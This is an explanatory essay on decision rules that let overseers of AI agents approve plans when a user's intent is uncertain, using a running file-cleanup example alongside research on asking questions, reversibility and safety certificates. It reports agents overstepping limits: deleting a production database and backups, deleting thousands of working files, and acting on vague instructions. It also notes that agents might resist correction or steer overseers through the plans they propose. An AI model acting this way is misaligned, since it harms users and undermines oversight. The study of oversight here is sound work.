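RDM's supporters generally avoid committing to a single probability distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing reintroduces one. Archive meets a standard of 50 under two of the three candidates, so if each candidate had a probability of one third, it would have a two-thirds chance of being good enough. Picking the plan that meets the standard under the most candidates is therefore the same as giving every candidate equal probability and picking the plan most likely to meet the standard. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that this was true of their own measure of robustness.

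Like other methods that weight candidates equally, counting also gives results that depend on how we divide the candidates. With a standard of 20, Archive wins because it passes under A and B, while List passes only under C. If we split C into three candidates, for lists sorted by name, size and date, List would pass under three and win.

An overseer could instead ask what share of the probability distributions in a credal set give a plan a good enough *expected* value. But if the overseer treats the size of each part of the set as its probability, the distributions can be averaged into one. Suppose A's probability might be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the overseer considers these equally likely. The overseer's probability for A is then their average, 0.6. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this objection to Savage.

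They answer that a measure on a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. But evidence may support no single distribution, as Levi holds, and then none in the credal set is the correct one. On this view, the share of distributions under which a plan is acceptable is more like the share of a committee that supports a motion than like the chance of an event.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this answer will persuade people, because writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one distribution is correct after all. Someone who counts futures can't give this answer, because exactly one future will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid in that case. The same is true of candidate intentions, since the user meant exactly one of them. An overseer who counts intentions is therefore using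 a prior and should be ready to defend it.

The prior sometimes makes no difference to which plan is most likely to be good enough. With a standard of 50, Archive passes under A and B, Delete only under A, and List under none of the candidates. Archive passes wherever either rival does, so no prior can make a rival more likely to meet the standard. With a standard of 20, the prior does matter, because List is more likely than Archive to be good enough if C has a probability above one half. It therefore seems worth comparing *which* candidates each plan satisfies before counting them.

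### Why good enough, and not best

A rule can favour robust plans without using a "good enough" standard. Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, which influenced RDM, scores each plan by how much of the space of probability distributions it is the best plan for. This rule still optimises, so Mogensen and Thorstad ask what justifies satisficing.

The economist Herbert Simon described people who save effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. This well-known reason for satisficing doesn't apply to robust satisficing, which compares all the plans at once and so has no search to shorten. The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon and argued that people may sometimes choose an acceptable option even when choosing a better one would require nothing extra. This would allow an overseer to approve a plan that is worse than a rival under every candidate,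 provided it meets the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this by treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition, so that the overseer can use other grounds to choose between the plans that pass.

Their positive argument comes from voting theory. They treat each distribution in a credal set as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter supports only their favourite plan, as in most elections. Robust satisficing corresponds to *approval voting*, in which voters support every option they find acceptable and the option with the most support wins.

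Approval voting is less vulnerable to vote-splitting than plurality voting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. Under plurality voting, if there are two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version.

The same thing can happen with the project files. We saw that if A's probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, and B and C share the rest equally, Archive is best over a range of about 0.24 and Delete over about 0.16, so the domain criterion picks Archive. Now the agent also offers to archive the files on an external drive, which is worth 72, 58 and 3 under A, B and C. Archive is then best over a range of 0.10, the external drive over about 0.14, and Delete still over about 0.16. The criterion now picks Delete, because the two similar archiving plans split the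 range where Archive was best.

With a required expected value of 50, Archive and the external drive are each good enough over a range of about 0.33, and Delete over only about 0.22. Adding the second archive plan doesn't shrink the first one's range, so Archive still beats Delete. This is useful when an agent writes the list of plans, because the agent can divide any plan into as many versions as it likes.

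This protection depends on a fixed standard for "good enough". RDM analysts usually call a plan good enough if its *regret* is small, but adding a plan can change the regret of the others. With a regret limit of 60, Delete and Archive both pass under all three intentions. If the agent adds the reckless plan that wipes the disk partition, Archive's regret under A rises from 30 to 80, and Delete wins alone. If the standard is instead a value of at least 50, the reckless plan passes only under A, and Archive still wins.

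Lempert and colleagues defend the regret version by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid choices that look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that irrelevant plans don't change the result. They also point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, but would not count as a failure under a regret standard.

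The voting argument supports approval voting over voting for a single favourite, but other methods might be better than both, and some of them need no standard. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing when probabilities are imprecise. They also doubt that anyone can defend the rule by its record in long-term policy, since its long-run results aren't yet available. An overseer of AI agents is better placed to judge the rule by its record, because users can often explain within minutes what they meant.

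### How wrong the best guess can be

*Info-gap theory* also looks for plans that remain good enough, but it starts from a best estimate. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed it for decisions in which information is severely lacking. The *robustness* of a plan is the largest error in the estimate that the plan can tolerate:

robustness of π = the largest α such that v(π, u) ≥ s for every u within distance α of the estimate.

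Here u is the uncertain quantity and s is the required value. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) describes this as immunity to failure and uses a second function to assess the prospect of a windfall.

Suppose the overseer's best estimate of A's probability is 0.7, with B and C sharing the rest equally. Delete then has an expected value of 64 and Archive about 59. If the overseer requires 50, Archive remains good enough until A's probability falls to about 0.47, so its robustness, the error it can tolerate in the estimate, is 0.23. Delete fails below about 0.58, so its robustness is 0.12. The overseer would choose Archive, even though Delete has the higher expected value at the best estimate. If the requirement rises to 58, Archive's robustness falls to 0.02 and Delete's to 0.05, so the overseer would choose Delete. A higher requirement leaves less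 room for error under either plan.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap theory for years. He objects, among other things, that it isn't new, and shows that its general model is a case of Wald's maximin. In the maximin version, the planner chooses a plan and a radius together. The pair's score is the radius if the plan meets the requirement everywhere within it, and zero otherwise. The pair with the best worst-case score is the info-gap choice.

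The more serious objection is that the analysis is *local*, because it stops at the failure nearest to the estimate. Suppose a folder may contain anything from 0 to 100 gigabytes, and the overseer's estimate is 50. One archiving tool works only between 40 and 60 gigabytes. Another has a bug that makes it fail only between 55 and 57. The first tool has a robustness of 10 and the second only 5, so info-gap theory ranks the first higher, even though it fails over 80% of the range and the second fails over 2%. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2009) gives a similar counterexample with two decisions compared over an unlimited range. If the estimate is little better than a guess, there is no good reason to care mainly about what happens near it.

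Ben-Haim rejects the comparison with maximin. He argues that an ordinary worst-case analysis needs someone to say how bad things could get, while an info-gap analysis doesn't need anyone to say how wrong the estimate might be. This is a practical advantage, since people often have a best guess without knowing how far off it could be. But it doesn't answer the objection about locality, because the first archiving tool's robustness is 10 however poor the estimate is.

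Ben-Haim (2012) also argues that robust decisions are sometimes good probabilistic bets. In the file example, Archive has an expected value of at least 50 at every probability of A where Delete does, so Archive is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the overseer thinks about the estimate. This reasoning doesn't work for the archiving tools, because each handles some sizes that the other can't.

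Info-gap theory seems better suited to doubts about quantities than to doubts about meaning. To apply it directly to intentions, an overseer would need to measure how far apart they are, and the clean-up request gives no basis for judging an archive closer than a list to freeing disk space. Misunderstandings are also often larger than a small error in how much to delete, since a user who wanted only a list wanted nothing deleted.

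### A planner that is unsure of its task

Some researchers put uncertainty about the task into the planner. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, study a robot that learns how to set a dinner table by watching people. If the people always put the dishes down before the cutlery, the order could be a rule or a coincidence. The robot therefore has a probability distribution over several descriptions of the task.

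Each description is a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for stating what must happen over time. A formula can require that the robot eventually places the bowl, never does something forbidden, or places the plate before the bowl. An ordinary reward for each state can't easily express rules about order. Shah and colleagues turn each formula into a small machine that tracks the robot's progress, then combine these machines into one. The robot gets its reward at the end, so standard reinforcement learning methods can find a policy.

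The reward depends on what it means to satisfy a distribution over formulas. A formula scores 1 if the robot satisfies it and −1 if not, and there are four ways to combine the scores:

- **Most likely** uses only the formula with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage** adds up the scores of all the formulas, regardless of their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret** multiplies each score by the formula's probability and adds up the results.
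- **Chance-constrained** keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. It drops the others and adds up the weighted scores of those it keeps.

The name "minimum regret" is misleading here, because the criterion is an average over a prior and isn't based on the largest regret. In one of the tests, the robot can satisfy either two formulas, whose probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15, or a third, whose probability is 0.8. The average is 0.6 for satisfying the third and −0.6 for satisfying the other two, so the "minimum regret" robot satisfies the third. Under minimax regret, the two choices would tie, because each fails a formula that the robot could have satisfied. Under maximum coverage, the robot satisfies the two improbable formulas, because that criterion maximises the number of formulas satisfied.

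In another test, three formulas each require the robot to visit a different corner of a small map, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under maximum coverage and "minimum regret", the robot visits all three corners. Under the most likely criterion, it always visits the first corner but may skip the others. Under the chance constraint with δ = 0.3, the first and third formulas have a total probability of 0.75, which is enough, so the robot may skip the second corner even though it could visit all three.

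In the dinner-table task, the robot had to place eight objects, stacking the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. This leaves 6,720 valid sequences. Shah and colleagues used a distribution over 25 formulas, learned from 30 demonstrations, in which the correct formula was only the fourth most likely. They trained a policy under each of four settings, then ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

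| Criterion | Formulas used | Successes on the robot (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different sequences in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimum regret" | 25 | 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula left out one of the ordering rules, so a robot that used it broke that rule about half the time. Using three formulas almost eliminated these violations. The correct formula wasn't among the three, so the ones used must have discouraged the same mistakes. The robot that considered all 25 formulas made the fewest errors, but it also used the fewest sequences. It needed the largest combined machine, with 3,025 states compared with 193 for the most likely formula.

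More generally, a *chance constraint* requires a plan to meet a standard with at least a given probability:

P(v(π, θ) ≥ s) ≥ 1 − δ.

Shah and colleagues' version only selects which formulas to count, so it doesn't guarantee this probability if the robot can't satisfy all the selected formulas. Even a true chance constraint doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining cases. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Delete has an 80% chance of being worth at least 0, so it passes with δ = 0.2. It would still pass if it were worth −40,000 under C. The dinner-table experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because every broken formula scored −1.

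## Asking, waiting and keeping actions reversible

The earlier rules give different answers because the overseer doesn't know which candidate is true. If only one candidate remained, maximin, minimax regret and averaging would all select the best plan under it. An overseer who can ask the user, or correct the agent later, can therefore avoid much of the conflict between the rules, although they also differ on which question to ask.

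### Which question is worth asking

Suppose the overseer can ask one yes-or-no question about the project files and asks, "Did you want only a list?" The answer separates C from A and B. If the user says yes, List is worth 20 and has no regret. If the user says no, both maximin and minimax regret select Archive, which is worth at least 60 under A and B. The guaranteed value therefore rises from 10 to 20, but the largest regret stays at 30 because a user who wanted disk space still gets 70 instead of 100.

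Asking "Did you want to free space?" separates A from B and C. If the user says yes, Delete is worth 100 and has no regret. If the user says no, maximin picks List, which guarantees 10, while minimax regret picks Archive, whose largest regret is 15. The question halves the largest regret but leaves the guaranteed value at 10.

The table also shows the average value if A, B and C are equally likely. Each column assumes that the overseer uses the matching rule after hearing the answer.

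| Question | Guaranteed value | Largest regret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Only a list? | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Free space? | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Make an archive? | 10 | 30 | 45 |

Like the other questions, the last one separates one candidate from the other two, but it is useless here. An overseer who uses minimax regret or averaging approves Archive after either answer. Under maximin, a yes changes the plan from List to Archive, but after a no the overseer can still guarantee only 10.

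An overseer with a floor of 20 should ask about the list, because no plan meets the floor under all three candidates without asking, but after either answer there is a plan that meets it.

Whether to ask also depends on the penalty for interrupting the user. If the penalty is 12 points, asking about the list lowers the guaranteed value to 8, and asking about space lowers the average to 43. Asking is then still the better choice only under minimax regret, because asking about space gives a largest regret of 27 instead of 30.

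Sometimes the overseer has to review plans before the answer arrives. Lutz and colleagues cite rescue teams, which have to practise their procedures, and hospitals, which have to validate treatment protocols. If there is time to review only two plans for the project files, Delete and Archive are still the pair with the smallest regret, but Archive and List have the highest guaranteed value.

### Asking how much an action is worth

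A user's wishes may not fit a short list of intentions, so the overseer may have to ask about values. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses *bound queries*, which ask whether an action in a given state is worth at least a number b. Regan and Boutilier set b at the midpoint of the possible range, so either answer halves the range. People find such numbers hard to judge, but the overseer can instead ask them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

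The simplest way to choose which action to ask about is to pick the one with the widest range of possible values. Regan and Boutilier's *current solution* method instead starts with the policy that minimises the largest regret and the rival policy that gives it that regret. It multiplies each action's range by how often one of these two policies takes the action, then asks about the action with the largest product. An action's value doesn't affect the regret between the two policies if neither takes it.

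In an earlier example, a colleague valued deleting at between −40 and 100, archiving at between 5 and 70, and listing at between 10 and 20. Suppose the agent could also email the files to the whole company, which is worth between −500 and 0. Emailing has the widest range, so the simple method is to ask about it, even though listing is better whatever the answer. If the agent can't randomise, listing has the lowest worst-case regret, 90, which occurs if deleting is worth 100 and listing only 10. Under the current solution method, the question is therefore whether deleting is worth at least 30. If the answer is yes, the overseer can approve deleting with a regret of at most 40. If it is no, the overseer can approve archiving with a regret of at most 25.

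Maximin can guide questions in a similar way, but it involves no rival policy, so an agent using it asks only about actions that the cautious policy already takes. Here the agent would ask whether listing is worth at least 15, and would learn nothing about deleting or archiving.

Regan and Boutilier compared these methods on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards and a simulated user who always answered correctly. Regret-guided questions reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions proved that it was. Except at the very start, regret-guided questions also led to better worst-case values than questions guided by maximin.

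The method left most of the user's preferences unknown. At the end, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width, compared with 16% when the overseer always asked about the widest range. A second test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. The servers would supply the answers in this setting, whereas few people would answer 200 questions about a folder.

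### Asking what the agent may change

People may find it easier to say what an agent is allowed to change than how much each action is worth. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The user has permitted some changes and forbidden others. The robot treats any change the user hasn't mentioned as forbidden until it gets permission.

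The robot may ask one question, covering up to k possible changes. It chooses the question as follows:

1. It finds the best route under each combination of permissions, and ignores any change that none of these routes would make.
2. For each possible question, it finds how much better a different question of the same size could have turned out.
3. It asks the question for which this largest possible loss is smallest.

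Here a worst-case restriction limits what the robot does, and minimax regret is used only to choose its questions, so a badly chosen question can make the robot slower but can't lead it to make a forbidden change. In 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A faster greedy method often did well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets. Compared with the algorithm, it did worst when the robot could ask about four and all ten were relevant.

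*Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers the case where the robot knows of no permitted route. The robot asks whether particular changes are allowed, aiming to ask about as few as possible, until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

This protection depends on the agent knowing what its actions will change. The coding agent didn't recognise that it had followed folder pointers into a developer's working files, so it had no reason to ask.

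### When language-model agents ask

Language-model agents often go ahead when they should ask, as the AgentAbstain tests showed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or clearing a build cache. It used 32 versions of the instruction for each task, which varied in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in every version.

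Across five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the agent affected the wrong target or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. When the agent acted, its actions were correct and safe in 68% of runs if the instruction named the target exactly, but in only 9% if the instruction was at the vaguest level.

The amount of damage a mistake could do made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained, and in 64.0% when it could have spread through shared or production systems. A larger possible loss is normally a good reason to ask first, whichever rule the overseer uses.

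DeepSeek-v4 asked the user in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains this difference. *AM-Bench* (2026), which adapts 48 tasks to study missing and ambiguous information, also finds that changing the program a model runs in can help one model and hurt another. Ji and colleagues turned off the usual confirmation prompts, and two of their three models were small, so their figures don't predict how often a supervised agent or a stronger model would make these mistakes.

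Telling a model to ask questions may not be enough. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted to do so either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask.

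Other training methods also give good results. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asks about 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decides whether to ask 84% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask questions that are relevant to a software task and that users can answer. The model matches GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. These scores are averages, so a question that prevents a rare disaster adds little to them. An overseer who needs to guarantee a minimum outcome would have to test separately whether the agent asks such questions.

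The timing of an answer also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear.

| When the agent learned the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the usual number of actions | 78% |
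| After 30% | 50% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Information about which data to use stayed helpful until about halfway through a task. On coding tasks, the success rate was still 71% when the goal was given after 90% of the usual number of actions, compared with 46% when it was never given. On office tasks, when the goal was given had no reliable effect, so these results don't give a deadline for every kind of work.

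Gulati and colleagues also let agents decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions per model on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude 50%. By then, an agent that has misunderstood the goal may have done a lot of useless or harmful work.

### Correcting the agent afterwards

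If the user isn't available, the agent may be able to act now and change course later. Suppose the user looks at the project folder the next day and explains what they wanted, and there is a 5-point penalty for changing course then. The agent can still restore or delete any files it archived, but it can't recover any it deleted.

| First step | A: free disk space | B: archive the files | C: only list them | Largest regret |
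|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 | 0 | −40 | 60 |
| Archive | 95 | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| List | 95 | 55 | 20 | 5 |

Maximin still picks List, but the choice between List and Archive now makes a difference of at most 5 points, instead of up to 60, so the overseer mainly has to avoid Delete.

Turner proves a general result of this kind in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns *proportional regret*, which is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst values attainable from the starting state. The result requires that:

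- for the first t steps, the agent is certain to stay in states from which it can return to its starting state in k steps, also with certainty;
- after t steps, a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with any other, and installs one that is optimal for the true reward function;
- rewards depend only on the state.

The proportional regret is then at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, whatever the true reward function is. Without correction, any policy could have a proportional regret of at least one half.

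To see why the bound holds, let n = t + k, and let V and W be the best and worst values attainable from the starting state. Let G be the reward from acting for t steps and then returning to the start.

1. The agent could return to the start and then act optimally, for a total of G + γⁿV. The corrected agent does at least this well, because acting optimally straight away can't be worse than going back first.
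2. Its regret is therefore at most (1 − γⁿ)V − G.
3. An agent could also repeat the round trip forever, for a total of G/(1 − γⁿ). The worst attainable value W can't be higher than this.
4. V − W is therefore at least [(1 − γⁿ)V − G]/(1 − γⁿ). Dividing the regret by V − W gives at most 1 − γⁿ.

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 14% if correction comes after ten steps and the return takes five. If correction and return take 69 steps in total, the bound rises to 50%, so slow correction gives much weaker protection.

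The bound also doesn't guarantee a useful minimum value when the worst outcome is terrible. If the best attainable value is 100 and the worst is −1,000, a proportional regret of 14% allows a loss of 154 points, which leaves a final value of −54.

The assumptions are also demanding. Returning to the starting state has to restore everything the user cares about, so restoring a file isn't enough if the agent has already sent a copy to a stranger. Turner calls the assumption about the supervisor optimistic, because an agent may resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. In one of Turner's examples, an agent has to make an irreversible choice at the first step, before anyone can correct it. Either option may be wrong, and a wrong choice loses all the attainable value.

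### When the true objective arrives later

Because worst-case regret can be too strict when some choices are irreversible, the related model in Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, uses averages. The agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At a random time T, a person reveals the true one, and the agent acts optimally from then on. The agent learns nothing about the reward before T, and can't affect when T comes. Its expected value is

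E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵀ V̄(s_T) ],

where the sum covers the steps before T and sᵢ is the state at step i. R̄(s) is the average reward in state s over the distribution, and V̄(s) is the average of the best values the agent could reach from s once it knows the reward function.

The first term measures how well the agent does while it waits, and the second measures how useful its position is when the answer arrives. In the file example, with equal probabilities and no penalty for changing course, the best value still available averages 60 if the folder is archived and 20 if it is deleted.

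If the person has the same chance p of revealing the reward at every step, this becomes an ordinary planning problem. The agent collects (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s) in each state and uses a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. A higher p gives more weight to keeping options open.

Turner and colleagues used this model to evaluate *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. They compared a penalised agent with an ordinary one in two small grid worlds, scoring both as if they learned the true reward after ten steps. The penalised agent did better for 78% of 1,000 random reward functions in a world where it could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, but for only 49% in a world where it could bump into a person.

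Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ. One possibility is that bumping into somebody hurts them without limiting what the agent can do next, so an agent can keep its options open and still cause harm. An agent that values its own options may also have a reason to stop people from correcting it. The model excludes this through the assumption that the agent can't influence when the correction comes.

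### Mistaken answers and costly delays

A user who wants an archive may honestly say yes to "Did you want to free space?", because moving the files elsewhere also frees space. The agent would then delete the files, which is worth 0 to that user. If a user who wanted only a list says yes by mistake, the result is worth −40. After "Did you want only a list?", the result is worth at least 5 even if the answer is wrong, provided that the overseer approves List after a yes and Archive after a no. So the question about freeing space reduces regret most, but it is also the more dangerous one to misunderstand. Before approving Delete, the overseer could ask directly whether the agent may delete the files permanently.

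If any answer could be wrong and the overseer doesn't know how likely that is, no answer rules out a candidate, so asking doesn't help under maximin or minimax regret. If the overseer can assign probabilities, the answer is still useful. For example, if the three intentions are equally likely and 10% of answers are wrong, a yes to the question about space raises A's probability to about 82%. Delete then has an expected value of 78, compared with 63 for Archive, but there is still a 9% chance that the user wanted only a list.

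Asking too often can make the answers less reliable. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. People who approve nearly everything may stop reading the prompts, so an overseer should save questions for cases where the answer could change the plan.

Some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent was reportedly working on a test system for the company PocketOS. The agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups, which disrupted car-rental businesses that depended on the company's system.

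Waiting can also do harm. In the earlier example, the disk is nearly full, so if the agent only lists the files and the user doesn't reply until tomorrow, tonight's backup will fail, which could do serious harm. Archiving the files tonight frees space for the backup, and the agent can still delete or restore them once the user replies. If archiving weren't possible, the overseer would have to choose, without knowing what the user meant, between deleting the files and risking the backup.

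## What a certificate should state

If nobody can ask the user which behaviour they intended, the overseer has to approve or refuse a plan while several possibilities remain. The overseer can turn the earlier rules for choosing plans into standards for approving them. The worst-case rule becomes a minimum for the plan's worst-case value, and minimax regret becomes a maximum for its largest regret.

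### A floor first, then regret

With a floor of 0, the overseer approves Archive and List but refuses Delete, which is worth −40 if the user wanted only a list. With a regret cap of 30, only Archive passes. A plan doesn't have to be useful to meet the floor, so List passes even though it gives a user who wanted disk space almost nothing. Usefulness does count under the cap, but a very harmful plan can still pass if every other plan is about as harmful.

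The cap also depends on which plans the agent proposes. We saw that adding the reckless plan, which wipes the disk partition, leaves Delete as the only plan within a cap of 60.

An overseer can avoid much of this by using both standards in order:

1. Remove every plan whose value is below the floor under any candidate.
2. Calculate regret against the remaining plans only, and choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

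With a floor of 0, the second step compares Archive and List. The best values are now 70 under A, 60 under B and 20 under C.

| Plan | Lowest value | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| List | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Archive ranks first, with a value of at least 5 and a regret of at most 15. The reckless plan falls below the floor, so proposing it no longer changes the result. Leaving Delete out of the comparison is reasonable because the overseer would never have approved it. But a user who wanted disk space gets 30 points less from Archive than from Delete, so a certificate that gives only the regret of 15 leaves out part of what that user loses because of the floor.

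Adding a plan that passes the floor can still change which plan the overseer approves. Suppose the agent offers to write a detailed catalogue of the files, worth 75 if the user wanted a list and 0 otherwise. The largest regrets become 70 for Archive, 60 for List and 70 for the catalogue, so the overseer approves List. This change is easier to defend than one caused by the reckless plan, since the overseer could have approved the catalogue. However, an agent can still steer the overseer towards a particular result by looking for harmless plans that produce it.

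How high to set the floor is also an open question. With the four plans Delete, Archive, List and the reckless plan, any floor above −100 and no higher than 5 leads to Archive. A higher floor leaves only List, or no plan at all. At −100 or below, the reckless plan passes and the overseer approves Delete. An overseer who can't defend an exact floor can at least check whether all the floors that seem reasonable lead to the same decision.

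*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) separates the value judgement that sets a safety threshold from the factual claim that a system meets it. In its example, one person considers a lift safe because its cables are a hundred times stronger than the load requires, and another thinks they should be a thousand times stronger. Engineers can measure how strong the cables are, but they can't determine from that how large the margin should be.

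The scales matter at both steps. Multiplying every value under C by 10 leaves the same plans above a floor of 0, because it doesn't change any signs. But it raises Archive's regret under C to 150, so the overseer approves List. The choice switches once the factor exceeds 4. The zero point also needs a definition, such as the value of leaving the folder untouched, because it can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

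The combined rule also can't make up for a missing candidate. An overseer who leaves out the possibility that a court needs the files will certify that Archive is worth at least 5, although it may be worth −200.

Finally, the overseer has to decide whether the floor applies to every run or to the average over runs. An agent that archives the files eight times out of nine and deletes them otherwise has an expected value of 0 under C, and more under A and B. It meets a floor of 0 on average, but one in nine of the users who wanted only a list loses the files.

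### The entries in a certificate

A certificate for Archive should therefore include more than the numbers 5 and 15. The table gives an example of what else the overseer should record.

| Item | Entry for Archive | If the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | A, B and C, with the evidence for leaving out others | A user with another intention has no protection |
| Scales | 0 means leaving the folder untouched, and a point is worth the same under every candidate | Archive may fall below the floor, or List may have the smaller regret |
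| Plans compared | Archive and List pass the floor, and Delete fails | The agent may have left out a better plan |
| World model | The tool checks each copy before removing the original, and the folder contains no pointers to other folders | Archiving may destroy files |
| Confidence | In 100 earlier requests, the candidate set always included what the user meant | The guarantee may fail more often than expected |

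Kaas and Habli call the conclusion of a good safety argument *fallible knowledge*, because people can have strong reasons to believe a system is safe and later discover a mistake. These entries in the certificate help another person look for such a mistake, for instance by searching the folder for pointers.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

The guaranteed safe AI proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues covers several of these entries. In it, a verifier checks a system against a safety specification and a world model. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should, if possible, allow for more outcomes than could really happen, so that errors make the verifier too strict rather than too lenient.

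Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if developers could write them successfully. The lowest level has no specification, and the highest covers everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as "keep a recoverable copy of every file", fall in between. In our example, this rule accepts Archive and List and rejects Delete, as a floor of 0 does, but it doesn't require anyone to assign values. However, it rejects Delete even when the user has clearly asked for permanent deletion.

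The verifier may produce an estimate that approaches a correct bound with more computation, rather than a proof or a firm bound. The overseer then also needs to know how far off the estimate could be when the computation stops.

Even a perfect proof covers only what is in the world model. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 working files could have had a valid proof of safety, if its world model contained no folder pointers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

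(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a world model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, it has about a 95% chance of completing a 50-step task without error but only a 61% chance for a 500-step task. An overseer therefore can't certify a long task just because the world model was reliable on short ones.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to state the assumptions, but stating them doesn't make them more likely to be true.

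### Bounding harm under every plausible theory

An overseer with many candidate intentions must decide which ones a certificate must cover. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose covering every theory that remains plausible given the evidence. A theory here predicts what the overseer will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. It can include an interpretation of what counts as harm, so each candidate intention can be part of a theory.

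The method starts with a prior over a list of theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its prior probability. If α is less than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

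true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the plausible set.

The proof has four steps:

1. As evidence arrives, the true theory's probability changes. One divided by this probability never rises on average.
2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × P(i*).
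3. This is more than α, and the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1. The true theory therefore stays in the plausible set.
4. The highest probability of harm in the set can't be lower than the true theory's, because the true theory is in the set.

Suppose the prior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the overseer wants the bound to hold with 95% probability. C has the lowest prior, so α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, say 0.009. We can count deletion as harmful if the user wanted an archive or a list.

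After the user complains about a full disk, candidates A, B and C might have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. All three stay in the set, so the bound on the probability that Delete causes harm is 1, and the overseer refuses Delete. The average probability of harm, weighted over the candidates, is only 0.10. If later messages change the probabilities to 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, B and C drop out, and the overseer can approve Delete.

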